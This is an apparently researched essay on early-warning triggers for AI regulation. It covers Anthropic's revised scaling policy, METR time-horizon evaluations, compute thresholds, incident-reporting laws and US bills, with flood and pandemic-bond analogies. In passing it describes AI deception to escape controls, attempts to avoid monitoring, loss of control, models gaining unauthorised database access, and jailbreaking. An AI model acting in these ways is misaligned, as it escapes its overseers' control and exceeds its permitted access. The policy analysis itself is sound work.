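Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. In a personal post of February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that for nine months Anthropic had been unable to argue convincingly that the risk from models like Opus 4 was low, but that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this gap the "grey zone" and expects it to last a long time.

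In 2023, Karnofsky and METR imagined a single threshold at which a company would either stop or use an escape clause that METR had suggested. The clause would let a company continue if its rivals were pressing ahead, provided it said publicly that its own work was no longer safe and campaigned for government action. He now thinks that a company in the grey zone could not persuade anybody. If it paused alone, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would gain customers, investors and staff.

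Under the cost-loss rule, a safeguard that imposes little burden can be worth adopting on weak evidence, which is why Anthropic switched on ASL-3 despite the grey zone. A pause of months or years would be far more burdensome, so the company would need much stronger evidence to justify it, and governments would need stronger evidence still to impose it on everyone.

Anthropic would have faced that choice at the next thresholds. Karnofsky understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. He thought Anthropic could achieve this only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by limiting its products so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though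 he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements.

Any trigger can create pressure to distort the measurement when the person who takes it also bears the consequences of the response. Bank managers have the same reason to delay recognising a loss. A harsher response increases the pressure, so a strict trigger can produce worse data than a mild one.

### A trigger that the company can rewrite

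Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models perhaps the most notable part of the company's 2023 policy. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned the old pairs of thresholds and safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to publishing a list of safety goals and regular risk reports on all its models, including those it uses only internally. It can still choose to pause, but if it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain in the report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to seek regulation.

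One commenter on Karnofsky's post regards this as a broken promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and dismissed his warnings that the company would change the security standard before having to meet it. The policy always allowed revisions, but people who relied on the employees' assurances had reason to expect a firmer commitment. He also doubts that the ASL-3 safeguards would hinder a serious attacker, because he thinks anyone can jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work. He admits he spent only about five hours on the question.

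Karnofsky replies to such criticism that rigid promises can also do harm, because a company that guesses wrong about the future must then work on the wrong safeguards. He does not believe that any leading AI company would pause alone for long because of such a policy, and prefers to admit it. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at blocking jailbreaks, because the whole company knew it had publicly promised to. A public goal can therefore change a company's behaviour even if nobody can enforce it, but mainly when the company can reach the goal without giving up too much.

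The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Karnofsky accepts that governments cannot leave safety to the companies, and METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the voluntary policies have also helped shape regulation, including SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The remaining dispute is whether a promise that a company will probably abandon under pressure is better than no promise.

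### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The company judged that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had revised that threshold in May.

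Part of the evidence, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), came from experts who worked with the model on stand-in problems, such as one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to repeat without AI, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated how new its ideas were.

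An indicator based on time saved would have nearly doubled, while one based on feasibility would have been low. Anthropic published no score on either measure that would have counted as crossing the threshold, so the threshold works as a discretionary trigger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. He expects someone will eventually find a way round the models' weaknesses, and doubts these tests would reveal it in advance. A model that produces bold but unworkable plans may need only one better method of checking them to become dangerous, and its earlier scores would not show how close it was to that point.

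### Time horizons as an early indicator

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first has skilled people complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's original method uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With b at 1, a model with an 8-hour horizon succeeds on 80 per cent of 2-hour tasks and 11 per cent of 64-hour tasks. The 50 per cent threshold is a convention, and an attacker may not need to succeed that often. If attempts were independent, an attacker who used the model to try a 64-hour task 20 times would have about a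 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but this rate is roughly consistent with the team's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

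A trend this regular can help a company decide when to start work. Suppose it thinks a model with a 200-hour horizon would need a safeguard that takes 12 months to build, and it tests models every six months. A model could pass the warning level just after a test and go unnoticed for six months, so the company needs 18 months' notice. The horizon doubles about five times in 18 months, so the warning level should be 200/32, or about 6 hours. Public models passed that level long ago. At the current pace they would reach 200 hours in about ten months, so the safeguard would be more than a month late even if work began today.

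The 200-hour danger level is invented, because nobody has shown which horizon corresponds to which threat. A model that can write software for days may not be good at helping a novice in a laboratory. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can more easily train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so the time horizon may rise faster than general ability.

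Testing also takes more work as models improve. To find where a model with a 27-hour horizon starts to fail, METR needs tasks longer than 27 hours. If it used 20 tasks of 108 hours each, and three people attempted each one, their attempts alone would take 6,480 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. With horizons growing tenfold in a year, the same exercise a year later would take more than 30 years of work. Painter saw an early sign of this in METR's tests of AI research skills, where models did about as well on tasks designed to take eight hours as people did in their first two hours.

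### Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

The tests differ in how early they warn, how they are likely to go wrong and who has run them.

| Test | Earliness | Likelier error | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on biology | Early, often before release | False alarm, since good answers may not help in a laboratory | Mostly developers |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Late, about eight months from start to result | Missed alarm, if few people finish | Outside researchers, partly funded by an industry body |
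| Exercises with experts | Before release | Either, without a set passing score | Developers |
| Time horizon | Shows a trend months ahead | Either, since no threat has a known horizon | METR |

No test in the table is early, accurate and independent at once. A company could reduce false alarms by using question tests only to decide which models need a laboratory trial, but it would then have to decide what to do with a model during the months its trial takes. In May 2025, Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards in the meantime, which works as long as the company can afford them.

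Independence is also difficult in practice. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of its risk reports only at a very high level of capability, though the company aims to start sooner. Karnofsky says impartial reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

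An outside assessment that autumn shows that independent evaluation can still leave much unsettled. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it requires that capabilities be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR examined the company from the inside and estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

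The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well to both sides. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the condition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company had already met it. Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. METR used a different baseline from the one in the policy, so even a precise estimate would leave room for disagreement. Under Karnofsky's reading of the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down unilaterally if it had met the condition.

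Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the removals mattered. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

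Painter expects it to become harder for developers to show that their models lack dangerous abilities. He thinks they will increasingly have to show that their safeguards work on models with those abilities. He also thinks some triggers may need to rely on how people use AI systems or on reports of incidents.

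## Can compute thresholds, usage records and incident reports serve as triggers?

Capability tests become slower and harder to interpret as models improve, so lawmakers have also tied rules to things that are easier to count. The European Union (EU) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a total they can estimate before training starts. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to danger, and most incident rules apply only after someone has been harmed.

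### The EU's compute threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for ignoring them since 2 August 2026.

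A developer can work out early whether its model will cross a threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose it plans to train on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and expects to get 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold in about 29 days. Because the developer has to book the chips in advance, it can do this calculation months before the model exists. If it rents the chips, the data centre's owner can check the total.

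Compute is only loosely related to risk, for reasons that Bommasani and colleagues set out in their report for California. Models that produce text, images or video need very different amounts of compute. Training methods also keep improving. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2027, and later models with the same ability would fall below a threshold set at 10^25. Developers can also get more ability from a given amount of training compute by training a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) or by letting a model compute for longer when somebody uses it. Finally, a model's training compute is the same whether it stays in a laboratory or millions of people download it.

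A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model and flag a harmless one. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve closer scrutiny.

### Compute compared with capability, cost and users

Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a threshold by when the value can be determined, how well it can be measured and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies these criteria to four measures and also shows how each is linked to risk.

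| Measure | Known when | Ease of measurement | Can outsiders verify it? | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly standard methods | Yes, if they run or monitor the computers | Weak |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Hard to compare between companies | Only with access to the accounts | Weak |
| Capability | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust | Yes, if they can test the model | Strong for misuse |
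| Number of users | After release | Hard for models that anyone can download | Partly, by monitoring the market | Strong for harm from widespread use |

The two measures most strongly linked to risk become available last. A rule that relies on them cannot effectively require a developer to secure its computers during training, because the developer would learn only after release that the rule applied. A regulator who wants to prevent the theft of an unfinished model therefore has little choice but to use compute or cost, while one concerned about biased hiring software can wait for the number of users.

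Without outside verification, companies may decide that a rule does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies make this decision, and very few complied. New York's new law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. California's SB 53 has no register, so officials must work out which companies it covers.

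The EU partly makes up for the weakness of compute as a trigger by letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can consider a model's test results, the size of its training data and its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that a model may pose systemic risk. A small model distilled from a powerful one is an obvious candidate for designation.

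The alert is a discretionary trigger, since the Commission decides whether to investigate and whether to designate the model. The panel can raise one about a danger that nobody foresaw when the law was written, but, as with the examiners' warnings about Silicon Valley Bank, nobody has to act on it. The panel also needs a reason to suspect a model, and the developer holds much of the evidence.

### What starts the reporting clock?

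Incident rules require a developer to report an event to the government within a set time. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires a report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines for general-purpose models.

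California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk. The second and third are theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, if either leads to harm such as death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law largely follows California's but has a shorter reporting deadline.

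| Rule | Deadline for reporting | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | From 1 January 2027 |

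A short deadline reduces only the time between noticing an incident and reporting it. If a developer takes three months to notice that a model has helped a criminal, a regulator with a 72-hour rule will still learn of it about three months after it happened.

### Theft before harm

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and the developer notices the next day. Under California law, the theft is not yet a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt. If the thief uses the model to plan an attack a year later, the developer may never learn of the connection. The government's best chance to act was when the developer noticed the theft, before the weights had spread.

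Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this a design fault in both the EU and California rules. They argue that a rule should not wait for harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. They propose three immediate triggers: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox.

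Their criticism is stronger for California than for the EU. The Act's definition requires harm in nearly all cases, but the code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that this duty covers models a company has never released.

The three triggers also differ in how easy they are to apply. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and a company can usually establish that someone has copied its files. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot has helped with a weapon, because help is a matter of degree and even repeating a chemistry textbook arguably counts. Without a minimum level of seriousness, this trigger would produce many false alarms.

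Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria, including the immediate triggers, on ten incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents would have called for international coordination, two for a lesser alert and three for no international response. The five included a hacking campaign in which attackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries.

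One of the three cases that led to nothing shows a gap in the criteria. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company did not alert the authorities. The criteria exclude this case because AI did not cause the attack, although the usage records may have contained the only early warning.

The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten incidents chosen to cover the main areas of serious risk. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. Estimating the false-alarm rate would require applying the criteria to a large sample of ordinary reports.

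### Harm that shows only in usage records

Some harms are small individually but large in total. At the peak of one episode, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were creating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of real people every hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image would score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the whole episode would score 4 or 5. The episode would not qualify as a catastrophe under SB 53, which defines one as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

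EU financial rules deal with this by making banks combine computer failures that share a cause. They also use several moderate thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting more than 24 hours. A similar rule for AI could group incidents by the flaw or ability behind them.

Other harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered whenever such users exist would always be in effect. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend a trigger based on an abnormal change in the rate, much as banks monitor whether fraud losses exceed a set tolerance.

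Usage records suit this kind of trigger because they cover many people and are available almost immediately. Suppose a company checks a random million users each week and normally finds 700 with these signs. The count would usually vary by chance between about 650 and 750, so a count of 800 would stand out within a week. A monthly survey of households could take years to detect a change that small.

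It is hard to decide what to count. If the company improves the software that looks for these signs, the count may rise with no change in users' health. Companies also measure different things, so Anthropic's figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude could severely weaken people's ability to judge and act for themselves. It found them in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Even a real rise would not prove that the chatbot was responsible, since more people in distress may have started using it.

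For these reasons, Gomez and colleagues would first agree on definitions, then require continuous monitoring, and only then set thresholds. Each company now chooses its own definitions and decides when to publish, and the companies that hold the records have the least reason to report bad news.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In one example, security researchers got into a database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. The researchers did little harm, but a criminal with the same access could have done much more.

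Near misses are more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. Gomez and colleagues found in April 2026 that no binding AI rule required companies to report near misses in general, although California's rule on deceptive models does apply before any harm occurs. Aviation has more experience with such reporting. NASA collects safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator and keeps them confidential, which encourages pilots to admit mistakes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries to work out when each design choice makes sense.

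The number of incident reports can rise even when danger does not. Suppose AI companies have 200 near misses in one year and report a tenth of them. The next year they have 150, but report 40 per cent because they have a new confidential channel. Reports triple, from 20 to 60, although near misses have fallen by a quarter. Voluntary reports about medicines have the same weakness, which is why regulators treat a rise as a reason to investigate.

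If a rising number of reports led automatically to restrictions, companies would have a reason to stop reporting, and the number would fall even if incidents did not. Regulators can reduce this problem by comparing near misses with serious accidents, which are harder to hide, or by following a fixed group of companies whose reporting habits they know. They also need staff to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the US system for mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years. They recommend starting with a narrow list of events, requiring reports from developers and inviting them from users.

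### Systems that never leave the company

Many rules apply when a company releases a model, but a company may use its most capable model privately for months. Kwon and Casper point out that such systems often have fewer safeguards than public ones and may be able to read private code, change other software or start training new models. Customers, journalists and independent researchers cannot warn others about these systems because they cannot use them.

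California and New York partly cover internal use. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and must send the state a confidential summary every quarter. But neither law defines "extensively", and the summaries need not include the underlying test results. Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. If a company ignores any change of less than 10 per cent, it could make an internal system 2 per cent more capable each week, and 29 per cent more capable over a 13-week quarter, without any single change reaching the threshold.

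Kwon and Casper suggest tying duties to what a system does, whatever the company calls it. A review could begin when the company starts relying on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. It could also begin when tests reveal a particular ability, or when incident reports show a pattern of worrying behaviour, such as repeated attempts to avoid monitoring.

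These triggers track the danger more directly than a compute total, but they depend on companies' own accounts. A limit on the total compute a company uses to run a model internally would be easier to check, although it could apply to a harmless system that does a lot of routine work. Regulators could also require companies to keep logs that inspectors can examine later. Since only insiders may know that a company has ignored a trigger, Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

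### What binds developers in December 2026

Two compute thresholds are now binding, the EU's at 10^25 operations and California's at 10^26. Both jurisdictions require incident reporting, and California's duties on internal use also apply. New York's rules start in January. Illinois lawmakers also passed a bill on advanced models in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Immediate triggers for theft and loss of control, thresholds for usage records and functional triggers for internal systems are still mostly proposals.

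*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports by urgency.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a federal executive order signed by early June set up voluntary reviews of new models. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a fixed deadline that does not depend on any sign of danger.

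Several bills in Congress would add federal triggers. A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve tracking of security and safety incidents.

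The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to what Gomez and colleagues want. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes stolen weights, loss of control and deception by a model, even if no one is hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's activities if a catastrophic risk were imminent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

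The July version also sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Officials would review the threshold at least every two years, but they could only raise it. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, in effect writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. This would close much of the gap that Kwon and Casper describe.

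The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits resemble the adaptive speed limit economists have proposed for risky technologies, and they would need a measure of capability that both the Center and the companies accept. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that developers would have to report incidents and that states could adopt stronger rules.

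The Commerce Secretary could order a halt in an emergency almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. By then, if progress continued at the pace METR estimates, AI models could complete tasks 32 times as long.

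## How can a trigger be early without raising too many false alarms?

No early sign of AI harm is, on its own, accurate enough to justify a costly measure. A government can still act on weak signs by taking cheap measures first and saving costly ones for stronger evidence. The choice of indicator also affects how early a government can act. In 2020 one disaster fund waited for COVID-19 deaths to mount before it released money, while another sent cash to families in Bangladesh days before a flood. Once money or careers depend on an indicator, people have a reason to manipulate it, as some Chinese cities appear to have done with air-quality readings.

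### Why most early alarms are false

Suppose a district has a 2 per cent chance of a severe flood each year. An indicator gives a warning in 90 per cent of the years when a flood is coming, and a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years when it is not. Of 1,000 such districts in a given year, 20 will flood and 18 of those will get a warning. Of the 980 that stay dry, 98 will get a false alarm. Only 18 of the 116 warnings are right, so a warning means about a 16 per cent chance of a flood. False alarms outnumber correct warnings because the 2 per cent starting chance of a flood, which statisticians call the base rate, is so low.

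A second indicator helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it is equally accurate, it will confirm, on average, 16.2 of the 18 true warnings and only 9.8 of the 98 false ones, so the chance of a flood when both give a warning is 16.2 / 26, or 62 per cent. Each independent warning multiplies the odds of a flood by 9 (0.9 / 0.1), from 1 to 49 at the start to 9 to 49 after one warning and 81 to 49 after two.

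Indicators are rarely independent. Two flood models may rely on the same rainfall forecast, and two measures of job losses from AI may rely on the same estimate of which occupations are exposed. The table assumes that the second indicator copies the first in some share of cases and is independent of it in the rest.

| Share of cases copied | Chance of a flood when both give a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
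| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 24% |
| All | 16% |

If the second indicator copies the first in one case out of ten, the number of shared false alarms nearly doubles, from 9.8 to 18.6. A regulator may therefore do better with a weaker second indicator from a separate source. If that indicator catches 80 per cent of floods and gives false alarms 20 per cent of the time, the chance of a flood when both indicators give an alarm would be 42 per cent. This is higher than with a more accurate second indicator that copies a fifth of its readings from the first.

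Officials who wait for both warnings miss 19 per cent of floods, compared with 10 per cent if they rely on one indicator, and they have to wait for the slower of the two. The chance of harm after a warning also depends on the base rate. If the base rate were 0.2 per cent instead of 2, that chance would be about 2 per cent after one warning and about 14 per cent after two independent warnings.

### Cheap steps first

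In a graded response, regulators take more expensive action only as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose a flood does $100 million of damage to a district. A full response, with evacuation and temporary barriers, costs $30 million and prevents all the damage if it comes in time. Preparing for a full response costs $1 million. Without preparation, a response that starts at the second warning comes late and prevents only half the damage. The table gives the totals for 1,000 districts in one year.

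| Rule | Cost | Damage prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response at the first warning | $3.48 billion | $1.80 billion | −$1.68 billion |
| Full response at the second warning, without preparation | $0.78 billion | $0.81 billion | +$0.03 billion |
| Preparation at the first warning, full response at the second | $0.90 billion | $1.62 billion | +$0.72 billion |

The graded response does best because the $116 million spent on preparation doubles the value of the later response. However, it still needs indicators that are reasonably independent of each other. If the second indicator merely repeated the first one's result in half of all cases, 71 districts would pay for a full response instead of 26, and the scheme would lose about $540 million.

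Under the cost-loss rule, a measure is worth taking after one warning if it costs less than about 16 per cent of the loss it would prevent, and after two independent warnings if it costs less than 62 per cent. Inspections, extra data collection and drawing up lists of people to pay can usually start after one warning, because officials can stop them without lasting harm. Restrictions on an industry and large payments should wait for a second independent warning.

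Measures at both levels need an expiry date. A district in the example gets a false alarm about once every ten years, so without expiry it would accumulate measures against floods that never came. Officials should need fresh evidence to renew a measure, not just the warning that started it. Measures must also last until data on the second indicator arrive, so preparations should not lapse after one month if the data take three.

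### Pandemic bonds

After an Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, the World Bank wanted to have money ready before the next outbreak spread. In 2017 its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of similar cover with reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met preset conditions, in which case the money would go to the poorest countries.

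The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the trigger conditions for a coronavirus. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. The disease had to cause 250 deaths in developing countries that borrow from the Bank, and at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Tests had to confirm more than 20 per cent of cases. Cases in the borrowing countries also had to be growing exponentially, as calculated by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide.

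COVID-19 easily met the thresholds for cases and deaths, and it passed the 12-week mark on 23 March 2020, according to the trade publication Artemis. The only remaining condition was the growth rate. AIR's first check, in early April, found that cases were not growing fast enough, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. Its next check covered the two weeks to 13 April, and on 16 April AIR reported that the outbreak had met the condition. By then almost 150,000 people had died, and more than five weeks had passed since the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic (Alloway, 2020, *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*). The facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries on 27 April and finished transferring it by 30 September.

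The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the trigger fired, or 0.62 per cent of the world total. The money came fairly early in the pandemic for them. But countries with few laboratories find few of their cases, so the real outbreaks were probably larger.

The conditions were strict partly because investors had to accept them. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely. A more sensitive trigger would have cost the donors more in interest, and they had already paid $107.2 million in premiums for the insurance. Jonas and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, argue that the Bank did not need it, since the Bank could draw on far larger funds of its own. The Bank had committed billions to fighting the virus before the bonds paid out.

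The delay would have mattered more in an outbreak that money could still contain. The Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The estimated cost doubled about every 18 days, and the bonds could not pay out for at least 14 weeks.

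The bonds also paid nothing when Ebola, the disease that had inspired the scheme, killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018. The conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda. The facility also had a separate cash fund, which a committee could spend at its own discretion, and this gave $61.4 million to fight Ebola in Congo.

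### Cash before a flood

In the same summer, the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food agency, used a forecast to send cash to poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step trigger. On 4 July 2020, models gave a more than 50 per cent chance that the river would reach a flow seen about once in five years and stay there for three days. This started the preparations, in which WFP staff phoned households on existing aid lists to check their details, without telling them that a flood was coming. On 11 July, the five-day forecast put the river more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which automatically released the cash.

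More than half of the 23,434 households received their money on 14 July 2020, on average about nine days before the water peaked in their area. Each household got 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks of food. The total was therefore about $1.2 million. In 2019, similar aid arrived 100 days after the flood peaked. The 2020 payment was the fastest the UN's emergency fund had ever made, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP’s anticipatory cash transfers*.

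| | Pandemic bonds | Bangladesh cash |
|---|---|---|
| What the trigger measured | Reported cases, deaths, spread and growth | Forecast river flow and level |
| State of the disaster when it fired | Almost 150,000 deaths worldwide | Forecast peak six days away |
| Time from trigger to payment | Up to five and a half months | Three days for most households |
| Source of the money | Investors and reinsurers | Mainly a UN emergency fund |

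Pople and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing 6,803 households that WFP paid with 2,235 that it did not. All were on the same lists, but WFP could pay only those with a working account at one mobile-money company. About 21 per cent of the paid households moved livestock to safety, against 17 per cent of the others. Three months later, children in 84 per cent of the paid households had eaten at least three meals the day before, compared with 80 per cent of the unpaid households. Life satisfaction was 2.4 on a ten-point scale in the paid households and 2.0 in the others.

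The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In a smaller survey that December, 29 per cent of households that did not get the cash recalled going a whole day without food, against about 11 per cent of those that got it, a reduction of 62 per cent. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because people were recalling events from five months before. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis, had also put it lower, at 36 per cent. By December the gap in children's meals and life satisfaction had closed, though adults in households that got the cash were still eating better.

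The households were not assigned at random, and those with working accounts had slightly more schooling. The results barely changed when Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, though some became statistically weaker. A larger gap is that nobody compared this cash with the same amount sent just after the flood. The study shows that early cash was better than no cash for the first three months, which is how long households would usually have waited for aid. The study also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the warning, since a sudden payment may have told families that a flood was coming.

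A false alarm would have wasted little money, because the cash would still have gone to very poor families, who mostly spent it on food. A measure that does some good even when no harm is coming can justify a lower threshold than one that helps only in a disaster.

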